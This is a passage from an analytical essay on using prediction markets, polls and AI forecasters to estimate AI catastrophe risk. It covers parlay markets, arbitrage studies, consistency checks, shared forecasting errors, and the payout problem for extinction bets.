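4. In some cases, the market maker then gets one more second to confirm or withdraw.

Kalshi's *Request for Quote (RFQ)* describes a similar system. Makers can't see one another's offers, and the winning maker has three seconds to confirm a combo. Users can combine only events that Kalshi lists as eligible.

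The makers are often large trading firms such as Susquehanna, according to Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data*, and ordinary users of the app can only accept or reject their prices. When Oddpool, a market data site, sent Kalshi 126 requests at busy times, only 13 makers replied, and the two most active each answered about half of the requests. Most replies took less than a fifth of a second, so programs must have set the prices.

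US rules limit which contracts people can combine. Polymarket's international site, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) does not regulate and which blocks US internet addresses, began offering combos on June 10, 2026 (O'Boyle, 2026). For its regulated US site, Polymarket registered combos with the CFTC as "Combinatorial Athletic Outcome Contracts". DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Launches Parlay-Style Combos Ahead of Football Season* says users of the US site can combine two to ten sports contracts. A combo of an AI capability and a government's response would need a different filing.

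### How a quote differs from a joint distribution

Dividing the price of a combo by the price of the condition gives a conditional forecast, as with WiseQ's combinations. In the earlier example, "AI can run a research lab unaided" (A) had a 50% chance and "AI catastrophe" (C) had a 10% chance given A, so a combo of A and C should cost 5 cents.

This works well only if the combo's price is accurate. If the market maker adds a cent, the implied chance of catastrophe given A rises from 10% to 12%. If A had only a 5% chance, the same cent would raise the implied chance from 10% to 30%. Legal Sports Report's *Polymarket Parlays In Beta Testing Before NFL Kickoff* puts bookmakers' margins on parlays at roughly four times those on single bets. If makers charged anything similar for combos on AI, the prices would be of little use for unlikely conditions, which matter most in a chain like Carlsmith's.

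The platforms also have no central set of probabilities for a trade to update. When someone buys a combo of A and C in an LMSR market with a joint distribution, the market's probability of C given A rises, and every forecast that depends on it updates. On Polymarket, makers who see the trade may or may not change their next offer, and the purchase doesn't move the price of either leg unless somebody trades on it. A maker's estimate of how A and C are related stays inside its program.

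Outsiders can't recover those estimates from the prices either. Quantcha's *Of Course Parlay Traders Are Getting Destroyed* points out that even someone who knew the price of every individual bet and every pair would struggle to work out how a maker would price three legs together. If three events each have a 50% chance and each pair has a 25% chance of happening together, the same prices would fit either a 25% chance or a 0% chance of all three happening.

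Finally, a maker can refuse to quote, whereas a subsidised market maker has to trade with everyone. Someone who asks for a price on an obscure combination of AI events may work at an AI company. A trading firm with no special knowledge of AI would be sensible to charge that person a lot or ignore the request, which leads back to the thin market problem.

### Prices that contradict each other

If a platform does not keep the prices of related bets consistent, traders can profit through arbitrage, which means buying and selling those bets in a combination that makes money whatever happens. This trading makes the prices consistent again.

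Rothschild and Pennock (2012), in *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, found that price gaps between exchanges closed slowly even in a US presidential election. On October 3, 2012, a trader could buy a bet on Mitt Romney for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell the same bet for 29.8 cents on Intrade. All ten of the popular contracts they compared had gaps between the two exchanges at some point, and profits of 1% to 5% after costs were common. To check that the gaps were real, they traded about $3,000 themselves. They found many more willing traders than the published offers showed, and estimated that the available profits were about ten times what those offers alone would have allowed.

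Prices within one exchange also sometimes conflicted. Some candidates were priced as more likely to win the presidency than their own party was. When news broke about a major contract, traders sometimes withdrew all their offers on related ones. Rothschild and Pennock, who both worked on WiseQ, argued that computers should handle the logic so that traders would be rewarded for having information rather than for doing arithmetic quickly.

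Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion about Polymarket in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, a larger study of markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Their main difficulty was finding related markets. They sorted markets by topic and closing date, and reduced each to its four most traded outcomes plus "anything else". They then gave a language model two markets at a time, asked which combinations of answers were possible, and counted the markets as related if an answer to one ruled out an answer to the other.

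For the US elections of November 5, 2024, they checked 46,360 pairs. The model classified 1,576 of them as dependent. An automatic test cut these to 374, and a manual check left 13.

They then searched the trading records for people who had exploited inconsistent prices, and estimated total profits of $39.6 million:

- About $10.6 million came from single questions where "yes" and "no" together did not cost $1.
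- About $29 million came from sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, such as the candidates for an office.
- About $95,000 came from related but separate markets.

The last figure is tiny, but it doesn't show that prices in separate markets agreed, because the study counted only pairs in which one answer strictly determines another. It used this rule because only those pairs allow a guaranteed profit. Most of the pairs it rejected had weaker links, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency. Nearly every link in an AI risk network is of this weaker kind. If the market misprices the chance of catastrophe given a race between developers, nobody can profit from the error without taking a risk, so arbitrage will not correct it.

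The total is also disputed. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) counts profits only when the data show a trader assembling a matching set of bets within minutes and locking in the gain. It finds $291,424 for the same year. It leaves out single questions because Polymarket's "yes" and "no" offers are mirror images of each other. A week of data with 308 million messages contained only 20 mismatches, all apparently technical glitches. The $291,424 should therefore be compared with the $29 million, and it is still about a hundred times lower.

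Gebele and colleagues' explanation of why some gaps last is more useful for AI questions than either total. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes must happen and each costs 32 cents. Buying all three costs 96 cents and is certain to pay $1, but the trader has to wait until the question is settled. If the three are overpriced instead, a trader can buy the "no" side of each and have Polymarket convert the set into cash at once. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes of underpricing and only 36 of overpricing.

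Closing a price gap becomes less worthwhile the longer traders must wait for the payout. A gain of 4 cents on 96 is attractive over a week, but over ten years it is 0.4% a year, less than a savings account would usually pay. Prices for AI questions that close in 2050 or 2100 could therefore be inconsistent by several points without offering enough return for anyone to trade on the difference.

Kalshi returns some of the money traders have tied up in mutually exclusive bets, which is a limited form of asset reuse. Quantcha says combos get no such relief, so makers have to cover each one in full even if they hold its legs.

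### Where the trading goes

Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) put the two platforms' combined volume at about $24 billion in April 2026, up from less than $5 billion the previous September. By late September 2026, prediction markets were handling $19.46 billion in a single week, according to ReadWrite. Much of this volume is in combos, also called parlays. They made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in volume from July to September, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (2026). Ordinary people will clearly bet on combinations in large numbers when the subject is sport.

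AI gets very little of this money. In one week of January 2026, Kalshi users traded over a thousand times as much on sport ($1.95 billion) as on science and technology ($1.8 million), the category that includes AI, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi, Polymarket Break Records in $5.9B Week for Prediction Markets*. Single events can draw even more. Fortune reported $5.7 billion in bets on the 2026 World Cup final, and Saguillo and colleagues cite more than $3.7 billion on Polymarket for the 2024 US elections.

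People who bet on AI mostly bet on which company is ahead. Polymarket's question on who would have the top-ranked model at the end of January 2026 drew $29.0 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*, and the February version drew $22.5 million. Both resolved within weeks, based on a public leaderboard. Kalshi's AI questions in February 2026 were similar, covering benchmark scores and the best coding model.

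A question closer to AI risk attracted much less money. In December 2024, Kalshi asked whether any major AI company would pause research for safety reasons before 2027. Some 14 months later, the question had drawn about $27,000, according to Longterm Wiki, roughly a thousandth of what the January leaderboard question drew. Its wording may have put people off. The answer depends on a report in the *New York Times*, and traders noted that companies often delay a model for safety without announcing a pause. The question was due to close within about two years, so a long wait can't be the whole explanation, and people may simply enjoy betting on a race more.

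Volume exaggerates these differences. Pew counts each contract at the $1 it could pay, even if it cost 2 cents. In the January leaderboard market, $7.5 million of the $29.0 million was on Meituan, a Chinese company that did not win, so a large volume does not necessarily mean that traders added much information. Sports bets also close quickly, and the same money can be bet again the next day. DeFi Rate's *New Report* cites an analysis of open interest, the value of bets not yet settled. By that measure, politics, elections and economics together were two and a half times as large as sport on Kalshi. Some people will evidently leave money in a slow market if they care about the subject.

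An AI risk market might not need much money to be accurate. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) compares the three platforms' Brier scores halfway through each question. After adjusting for the mix of topics, Hypermind scored 0.119, Kalshi 0.151 and Polymarket 0.155. Hypermind uses play money and has paid its best traders €72,000 in prizes over 12 years, or about €63 for each of the 1,141 markets in the study. Hypermind made the comparison itself, and the platforms rarely asked the same questions, so the result is weak evidence that Hypermind is better, but reasonable evidence that a small subsidy can pay for useful forecasts on politics and economics. It may not carry over to AI risk, because Hypermind's traders usually learned the answers within months or a few years, and those who did well could collect a prize every year.

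## Polls and AI forecasters in place of traders

Hypermind's record suggests that an AI risk market could be cheap to run. An organiser could also do without traders by asking people for the probabilities in a network and combining their answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its conditional trees. This approach loses little accuracy if polls do as well as markets and someone can make the separate answers consistent.

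### Polls against markets

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which won the IARPA tournament that DAGGRE also entered. The project ran markets and prediction polls side by side. In a prediction poll, people report probabilities and are scored with a proper scoring rule, and a program combines their reports.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* compares markets and polls on 136 questions from the tournament's final season. Each year the project had promoted the top 2% of its forecasters to superforecasters. In the final season, one group of superforecasters traded in an LMSR market, and another forecast in a team poll, where teammates could discuss the questions. Of two larger groups of ordinary forecasters, one also used an LMSR market and the other a team poll. The table gives each group's average Brier score, on the doubled scale.

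| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters instead of ordinary crowds lowered the error by about 21%, even though the ordinary crowds were three times as large. Using polls instead of markets made a much smaller difference, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Part of that difference came from a statistical adjustment that the project applied only to the polls. Applying the same adjustment to the superforecasters' market prices would have lowered the error of those prices from 0.173 to 0.161.

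An earlier comparison by the project favored polls over markets, but the markets it used were double auctions. When the project randomly assigned traders to the two kinds of market, the LMSR did better, with an average score of 0.211 against the double auction's 0.245. The double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. A link in an AI risk network would have far fewer traders and stay open for years, so a double auction is the wrong market to compare with a poll on this subject.

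The study's most encouraging result for forecasting AI risk is how well small crowds did. A plain average of two superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people in all, scored about 0.176, which is better than 430 ordinary forecasters did with the project's most sophisticated formula. A narrow question may therefore need only a couple of dozen good forecasters, if an organiser can find them.

Polls make good forecasters somewhat easier to find. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets, where one large bet can decide a trader's rank. But the top forecasters from both systems did equally well when the project put them in the same poll. These records came from questions that typically closed within a few months, and nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2050.

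A poll also records each person's answers, so an organiser can publish separate figures for worried experts and for sceptics, while a market would show one price somewhere between them.

### An adjustment that breaks the links

The project's adjustment, called extremizing, pushes a crowd's forecast away from 50%. If the average forecast is p, the adjusted forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a number a above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. The usual reason for doing this is that each person knows only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, so the average is too cautious. For ordinary team polls, the project set a at 1.5, which turns 20% into 11% and 80% into 89%.

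An organiser should be careful about using this routine correction in a risk network. At that setting, it would cut a 1% forecast of catastrophe to 0.1%. The project chose its setting using past geopolitical questions, which provide little evidence about whether a 1% forecast of catastrophe is too high.

The adjustment can also make consistent forecasts inconsistent. Suppose a crowd gives A a 50% chance, B a 40% chance if A happens, and both together a 20% chance. The adjustment changes these to 50%, 35% and 11%, but the chance of both should then be about 18% (50% of 35%). The organiser can avoid this by adjusting only the probabilities in the network's tables and calculating all others from them. The results still depend on which probabilities the tables hold.

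### Making separate answers agree

People give inconsistent forecasts even without an adjustment. Let A be "AI can do most AI research unaided by 2030" and B be "an AI failure does $1 trillion of damage by 2040". Suppose a poll gives these answers:

- P(A) = 40%
- P(B|A) = 30%
- P(B|not A) = 5%
- P(B) = 8%.

The first three estimates imply that P(B) is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 15%, almost twice the 8% that people gave when asked directly. The organiser could replace the 8% with 15%, or keep the 8% and adjust the first three estimates to match.

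*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise that was designed for AI but works for anyone's forecasts. It treats the four answers as prices in separate LMSR markets and imagines an arbitrageur trading against them. The reconciled forecasts are the prices that would result from the trades with the largest guaranteed profit.

In this example the calculation is short:

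1. Convert the two rival figures for P(B) into odds. They are 15/85 = 0.176 and 8/92 = 0.087.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives 0.124, or a probability of 11.0%.
3. Keep the chance of A given each answer to B. From the original parts, this is 80% if B happens and 33% if it does not.
4. Recalculate the other forecasts from these numbers.

| | As given | Trusting the parts | Trusting the total | Compromise |
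|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| B if A happens | 30% | 30% | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| B if A does not happen | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| B overall | 8% | 15% | 8% | 11.0% |

With b at 100, the arbitrageur's certain profit is 1.2 points, which also serves as a measure of how inconsistent the answers were.

A combinatorial market avoids this problem only because each edit overrides any earlier ones that conflict with it. A trader who entered the three parts and then set P(B) to 8% would produce the "trusting the total" column. Setting P(B) first and then entering the same three parts would produce the "trusting the parts" column.

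No formula can show whether the direct answer or the one calculated from the parts is wrong. People may have thought harder about the direct question, or answering the parts may have reminded them of a route to disaster they had forgotten. If the organiser knows which is more likely, that answer should get more weight. Asking the forecasters to look again, as in the conditional trees study, is better still. With hundreds of linked questions, the organiser also has to reconcile all the answers at once, which requires much the same computation as a combinatorial market and is subject to the same limits on treewidth.

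### A Bayesian network as the combining formula

Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested another use of networks on 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people made on 303 questions in the Good Judgment Project. The networks estimated the chance that an event would happen from facts about a single forecast, such as its value, its distance from the crowd's view and the time left on the question. Martin compared them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and with a weighted and extremized average of the crowd's forecasts.

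The methods were compared by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a random forecast from a question that ended "yes" than to a random forecast from a question that ended "no". Guessing scores 0.5. The weighted average scored 0.985, the best network 0.940 and the best regression 0.839. Networks with links between their inputs did no better than networks without them.

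The simple weighted average clearly beat the networks, but this is very weak evidence about networks of linked questions, because Martin's networks linked features of a single forecast and left out the tournament's conditional questions. The networks also used less precise data than the weighted average, which kept its full precision. The best network sorted forecasts into six bands and their distance from the average into four. The AUC also measures only ranking, so a method that gave 2% to everything that happened and 1% to everything that did not would get a perfect score.

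### AI forecasters catch up

People will not forecast most of the links between questions, whether the organiser uses a market or a poll. A language model could forecast every pair of questions in a network and update its forecasts whenever the news changed. It would not need a reward, which matters for the late steps of a chain, where the LMSR pays traders almost nothing. Its forecasts would be useful only if they were accurate.

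The main test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from prediction platforms, and programs generate the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly more accurate than the best model. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

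The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, even though much of their skill comes from discussion and revision. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasts, but the project's own results with teams support the objection.

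Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots, and this comparison with current human forecasts points the same way as ForecastBench. On its head-to-head score, where zero is a tie, the bots were 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they were 1.25 points behind in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 behind in the summer, and that the summer gap was well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The questions are short-term, and the spring set covered events due between January and May. On questions of that kind, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters.

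### Copied prices

For each question taken from a prediction platform, ForecastBench gives contestants the market price, so a system could do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses 423,396 forecasts on settled questions to calculate what a forecaster would score by simply copying the displayed price. On ForecastBench's index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, copying the price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. None did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

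The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so copying them does not explain the parity result. Copying still matters because most links in an AI risk network have no market price to copy. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price, and they typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than forecasting 50% every time. The leading systems can search the news and would surely do better than these simple models, but nobody has tested them both with and without prices.

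*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a strong system can add information that market prices lack. In the system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents search the news and forecast separately, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a last step pushes the answer away from 50%. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone, which could not have happened if the system had only been repeating prices.

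That test used questions whose answers were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about outcomes often leaks into such tests. Alur and colleagues built a check for leaks. They also tried the system on live markets, where it was competitive, though they call the sample modest.

### Whether AI can fill in the links

The parity claim of July 2026 rests on single questions, so it does not show that a model can account for connections between questions. ForecastBench has also generated combination questions, which ask for the chance that several events all happen. Combinations of unrelated events would be a poor test of this ability, because a model can answer them by multiplying the probabilities of the individual events.

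Paleka and colleagues tested the links more directly. They asked 2024 models for related forecasts in separate conversations and checked whether the answers obeyed the rules of probability, such as P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B). OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke this rule in 41% of cases built from forecasting-platform questions and 66% of cases built from news articles. A case counted as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The $1 trillion example above would also have narrowly failed.

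Models have improved so much since 2024 that these rates are probably out of date, but the relationship between consistency and accuracy is more likely to last. Across the models, consistency on this rule correlated with accuracy on ordinary questions at up to 0.92, partly because better models are better at both. An organiser could therefore use consistency as an early sign of which model to trust with questions that will not close for decades.

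When Paleka and colleagues used the arbitrage method to correct a small model's forecasts, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the correction, but not reliably more accurate. A model that gives 50% for every question satisfies several of the rules. Reconciling forecasts therefore makes a network usable, but any gain in accuracy has to come from something else.

Breaking a question into parts may make AI forecasters more accurate. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI forecasters' Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when they worked through subquestions first. This is the nearest thing to evidence that a model would benefit from a network. But working through subquestions also involved more research, which could explain the gain by itself.

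The same project makes a network with thousands of questions look much more feasible. Its AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents rejected all but 1,499. About 4% of the remaining questions were unusable, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. The agents also resolved the questions, with an error rate of about 5%. Those questions closed within three months and were mostly about topics such as regulation, court cases and economic data. Deciding whether an AI has "evaded its developers' restraints" is harder, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

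### When the forecasters make the same mistake

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. If n forecasters have errors of the same size, and every pair of them has a correlation of r between their errors, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With r at 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth two. A hundred runs of one model could easily be in that position.

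Several findings suggest that different models share errors too. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices, so when the market is wrong, those forecasts will usually be wrong too. Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge towards 50%, such as by giving 60% when 85% would be right. In Bosse and colleagues' project, two copies of a model with the same instructions settled questions differently 70 times, while a third copy with different instructions differed from each of them about 100 times. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the top ten. Weak bots could explain that result without any shared error, but it shows that adding more bots is no substitute for choosing good ones.

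None of this measures how often models from rival companies make the same mistake about the same event. An organiser would need that figure to know how much a second or third model adds.

Shared errors do more damage in a network than in a list of separate questions, because they compound when the network multiplies probabilities. If a chain has four steps that should each have a 50% chance, its overall probability should be 6.25%. If two of the estimates are 10 points too high and two are 10 points too low, the chain comes out at 5.8%, close to the right answer. If one model estimates all four steps and is 10 points too high every time, the chain comes out at 13%. Hedging makes a chain of likely steps come out too low. Four steps at 85% give 52%, but if a model hedges each estimate down to 60%, they give only 13%.

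Alur and colleagues correct for hedging by stretching forecasts away from 50%, using a curve fitted to past results. This works for the kinds of question that have past results, but for a conditional forecast about 2050, the organiser would have to assume that the model hedges by the same amount as it does on those questions. A more practical safeguard is to use different models for different parts of the network and have people check the links that most affect the ultimate question.

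### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasters would most need to be right about AI progress, but their record on it is not good. In the October 2025 post, Bastani and colleagues mention that Nate Silver had recently given AI 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. AI reached that level on ForecastBench about nine months after the post. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* did better by extending the trend, which gave a projection of parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

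In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025 and found the two groups equally accurate overall. That result combines all four subjects, so the groups could still differ in accuracy on AI.

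Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard benchmarks. They also gave a low probability to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

These misses complicate the Good Judgment Project's main lesson, which was to pick people with the best records. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on other subjects, and those records have been a poor guide to their accuracy on AI progress. The misses do not show that the worried experts are right about extinction, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about what it will do. Three years is also a short period, and forecasters who now overcorrect could miss in the other direction.

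### One underestimate, many wrong forecasts

AI progress affects almost every question in a network about AI risk, so an error in forecasting it spreads to other forecasts. Suppose forecasters again consider A, "AI can do most AI research unaided by 2030", and give it a 20% chance when the evidence supports 60%. B is again the $1 trillion failure, with a 30% chance if A happens and 5% if it does not. Let C be "governments cannot shut down a dangerous AI system in 2040", with a 50% chance if A happens and 10% if it does not. B and C are otherwise independent.

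| | With A at 20% | With A at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 20% |
| C | 18% | 34% |
| Both B and C | 3.4% | 9.2% |

The single forecasts are about half what they should be, and the forecast of both together is little more than a third of what it should be. Adding more questions that depend on A would further increase the error in the combined forecast.

The forecasts would also seem to support one another. A reader who saw low probabilities for B, C and twenty similar events might take them as twenty-two separate reasons for calm, when they all reflect the same opinion about A. The same problem affects scoring. Forecasters will do badly on many linked questions at once if A happens and well on many if it does not, so the questions together are close to a single test, much as the 51 presidential races of 2012 were partly one test of the national polls.

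A network makes this kind of error easier to correct. When someone raises A from 20% to 60%, the probabilities of B and C update too. This fixes the error fully only if the mistake was confined to A. Forecasters who expect slow progress before 2030 probably also expect it afterwards, and so will have set the 30% for B given A too low. If that figure should be 50%, the true chance of B is 32%, but correcting A alone raises the estimate only to 20%.

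AI forecasters could make the repair harder. They learned from text written largely by people who underestimated AI, and many of their forecasts stay close to market prices. An organiser who used one model to fill in the tables and another to check them might learn nothing about whether the tables were right, even if the models agreed.

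## Catastrophes that cannot be paid out

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could see their mistake within three years, but if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to see that forecasters gave extinction too low a probability.

### Why the price falls towards zero

A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by the end of 2100 is worthless to its owner, however likely extinction is, because the owner would be dead when it paid. The opposite bet pays in every future in which anyone can collect. If the contract trades at 5 cents, a trader who thinks extinction has a 20% chance should therefore be as eager to sell it as one who thinks the chance is 0.1%, so the price tends towards zero whatever traders believe.

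Proper scoring rules have the same problem. Under the LMSR with b at 100, a trader who lowers the forecast from 5% to 1% gains 4.1 points in every future with survivors, while one who raises it from 5% to 20% loses 17.2 points. Forecasters can only receive a Brier score if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so a forecast of 0% always scores best.

People do not always follow these incentives. Many forecasters on Metaculus and the few traders on Manifold put the probability of extinction well above zero, perhaps because they care about the answer. Their forecasts may be honest even though the scoring does not reward honesty on this question.

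### Waiting until 2100

Most extinction questions also have problems that affect questions survivors can settle, including the long wait for payment. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI does most paid work at the end of 2100, 74 years from now. The contract costs 50 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 60%. The expected profit is 10 cents whether the market pays tomorrow or in 2100, but $1 invested elsewhere at a 5% annual return would grow to about $37 over those 74 years.

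- A profit of 10 cents in 2100 is worth about 0.27 cents today, so the incentive to correct the price is 37 times weaker.
- The 50 cents would grow to $18.49 elsewhere, while the contract's expected payout is 60 cents.
- Even a trader who knew that the answer was "yes" would only double the money, a return of 0.94% a year.

The wait also biases prices. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens costs 5 cents, and the question closes in two years. Someone who believes the chance is 7% expects a 40% return from buying. Someone who believes it is 3% has to stake 95 cents on "no" and expects a return of about 2%. Money invested at 5% a year would earn about 10% over the same period, so only the buyer has a reason to trade, and contracts on unlikely disasters stay overpriced.

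On an extinction question, this bias counteracts the fall towards zero. Anyone who sells at 5 cents and survives is certain to profit, but the sale ties up 95 cents until 2100 for a return of 0.07% a year. A price of 5 cents might mean only that nobody finds it worthwhile to push it lower.

Platforms can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open bets, as Kalshi has done since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested this with language models as traders. Increasing the wait from four days to two years biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in an earlier study of real markets. Interest removed about 83% of the wait's effect on accuracy. It also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

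This is encouraging for questions that close within a few years. But language models may not trade like people, and two years is a small part of the 74 until 2100. The real platforms also pay interest on a bet's current value, so a trader whose contracts fall from 50 cents to 25 earns half as much interest while waiting. A sponsor could instead invest every stake, so that the $1 contract paid about $37 in 2100. This would compensate traders for the wait if they trusted the sponsor to last that long, but it would not help a trader who expects extinction.

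### Rare events and worthless prizes

Accurate forecasts of very small probabilities are hard to reward, even when the question resolves quickly and everyone survives. Under the LMSR with b set to 100, a trader who correctly lowers a forecast from 1% to 0.1% expects to earn only 0.7 points. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they can practise judging probabilities below 1%.

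Some catastrophes would leave survivors who no longer wanted the prize. After a disaster that killed 95% of people, the winner of a bet might find no bank to pay it and nothing to buy. Let v be the value of $1 after the catastrophe relative to its value otherwise. A trader who believes the probability is p will then be willing to buy only below a price of

p × v / (p × v + 1 − p)

If p is 20% and money keeps a tenth of its value, this limit is 2.4%. In the extreme case of extinction, v and the price are both zero. The bias can also be upward. After a smaller disaster that left people poor but the economy working, money might be worth twice as much to them, and the same trader would pay up to 33%. An organiser who knew v could correct for it, but traders will disagree about v as well as p.

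### Links that nobody can score

A network about AI risk contains some links that events will score and others that they never will. Let C be human extinction by 2100. If the pathways to it do not overlap and cover every way it could happen, then

P(C) = P(pathway 1) × P(C|pathway 1) + P(pathway 2) × P(C|pathway 2) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two pathways. There is a 30% chance that an AI system escapes its developers' control by 2040, and a 10% chance that no system escapes but someone uses AI to release a dangerous pathogen by then. Traders will probably live to see whether these events happen, so a market can score both forecasts. It can't properly score the chance that either event leads to extinction. The table keeps that chance at 5% for the pathogen and varies it for the escape.

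| Extinction if an AI escapes | Contribution of escape | Contribution of pathogen | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

P(C) rises eightfold while every scored forecast stays the same. By comparison, correcting the chance of an escape from 30% to 40% would raise P(C) only from 2.0% to 2.5% if the unscored link were 5%. A network could therefore have an excellent record on every scored question and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of eight. The low value of information in the conditional trees study suggests that near-term indicators cannot remove much of this uncertainty.

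Leaving these links open to trading could also distort the forecasts that can be scored. Suppose the escape link is 20%, so that P(C) is 6.5%. A trader can push P(C) almost to zero and gain 6.7 points in every future with survivors. In a market with one joint distribution, that edit also lowers the chance of an escape from 30% to 25.7%, because survival counts as evidence that no AI escaped. Other traders can profit by moving the forecast back, but they would be correcting an error caused by the payout problem.

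An organiser would do better to keep extinction out of the market. Traders could bet on the pathways, experts or a poll could estimate the probabilities of the final links to extinction, and the organiser could publish P(C) for a range of those probabilities. It would still be hard to get careful estimates for the final links. The LMSR would pay little for forecasts so far along a rare branch, even if someone could score them.

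### Betting on smaller catastrophes

Organisers can ask forecasters about disasters that would leave people able to collect a payout. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked separately about extinction and "catastrophic" risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose clusters of early warning signs. Each sign should correlate strongly with the distant outcome but weakly with the other signs, so that it adds new information.

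A market could, for example, take bets on whether AI will kill at least a million people by 2050. The organiser would multiply the price by the chance that such a disaster leads to extinction. If the price is 4%, the result is 0.04% when that chance is 1% and 0.8% when it is 20%. The bets would not score the estimate of that chance, and Metaculus forecasters disagreed widely about a similar link in the Ragnarök questions.

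The substitute can also leave out the cases that matter most. Extinction kills more than a million people, so the answer would be "yes", but nobody could collect. If the true chance of a million deaths is 4%, and a quarter of that is sudden extinction, traders who care only about the payout will price the contract at about 3%. The market works better if the disasters come in stages, with enough time to pay the winners before the next one, and is least informative about an AI that gives no warning.

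### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can avoid the payout problem by having the one who expects extinction take the money now and repay a larger sum if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

If G is what the payment would have grown to elsewhere and R is the agreed repayment, both sides break even at a probability of

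p = 1 − G/R

The pessimist gains on average if the chance of extinction is higher than p, and the optimist gains if it is lower. Unlike an ordinary market, this arrangement gives both sides a reason to act on their beliefs.

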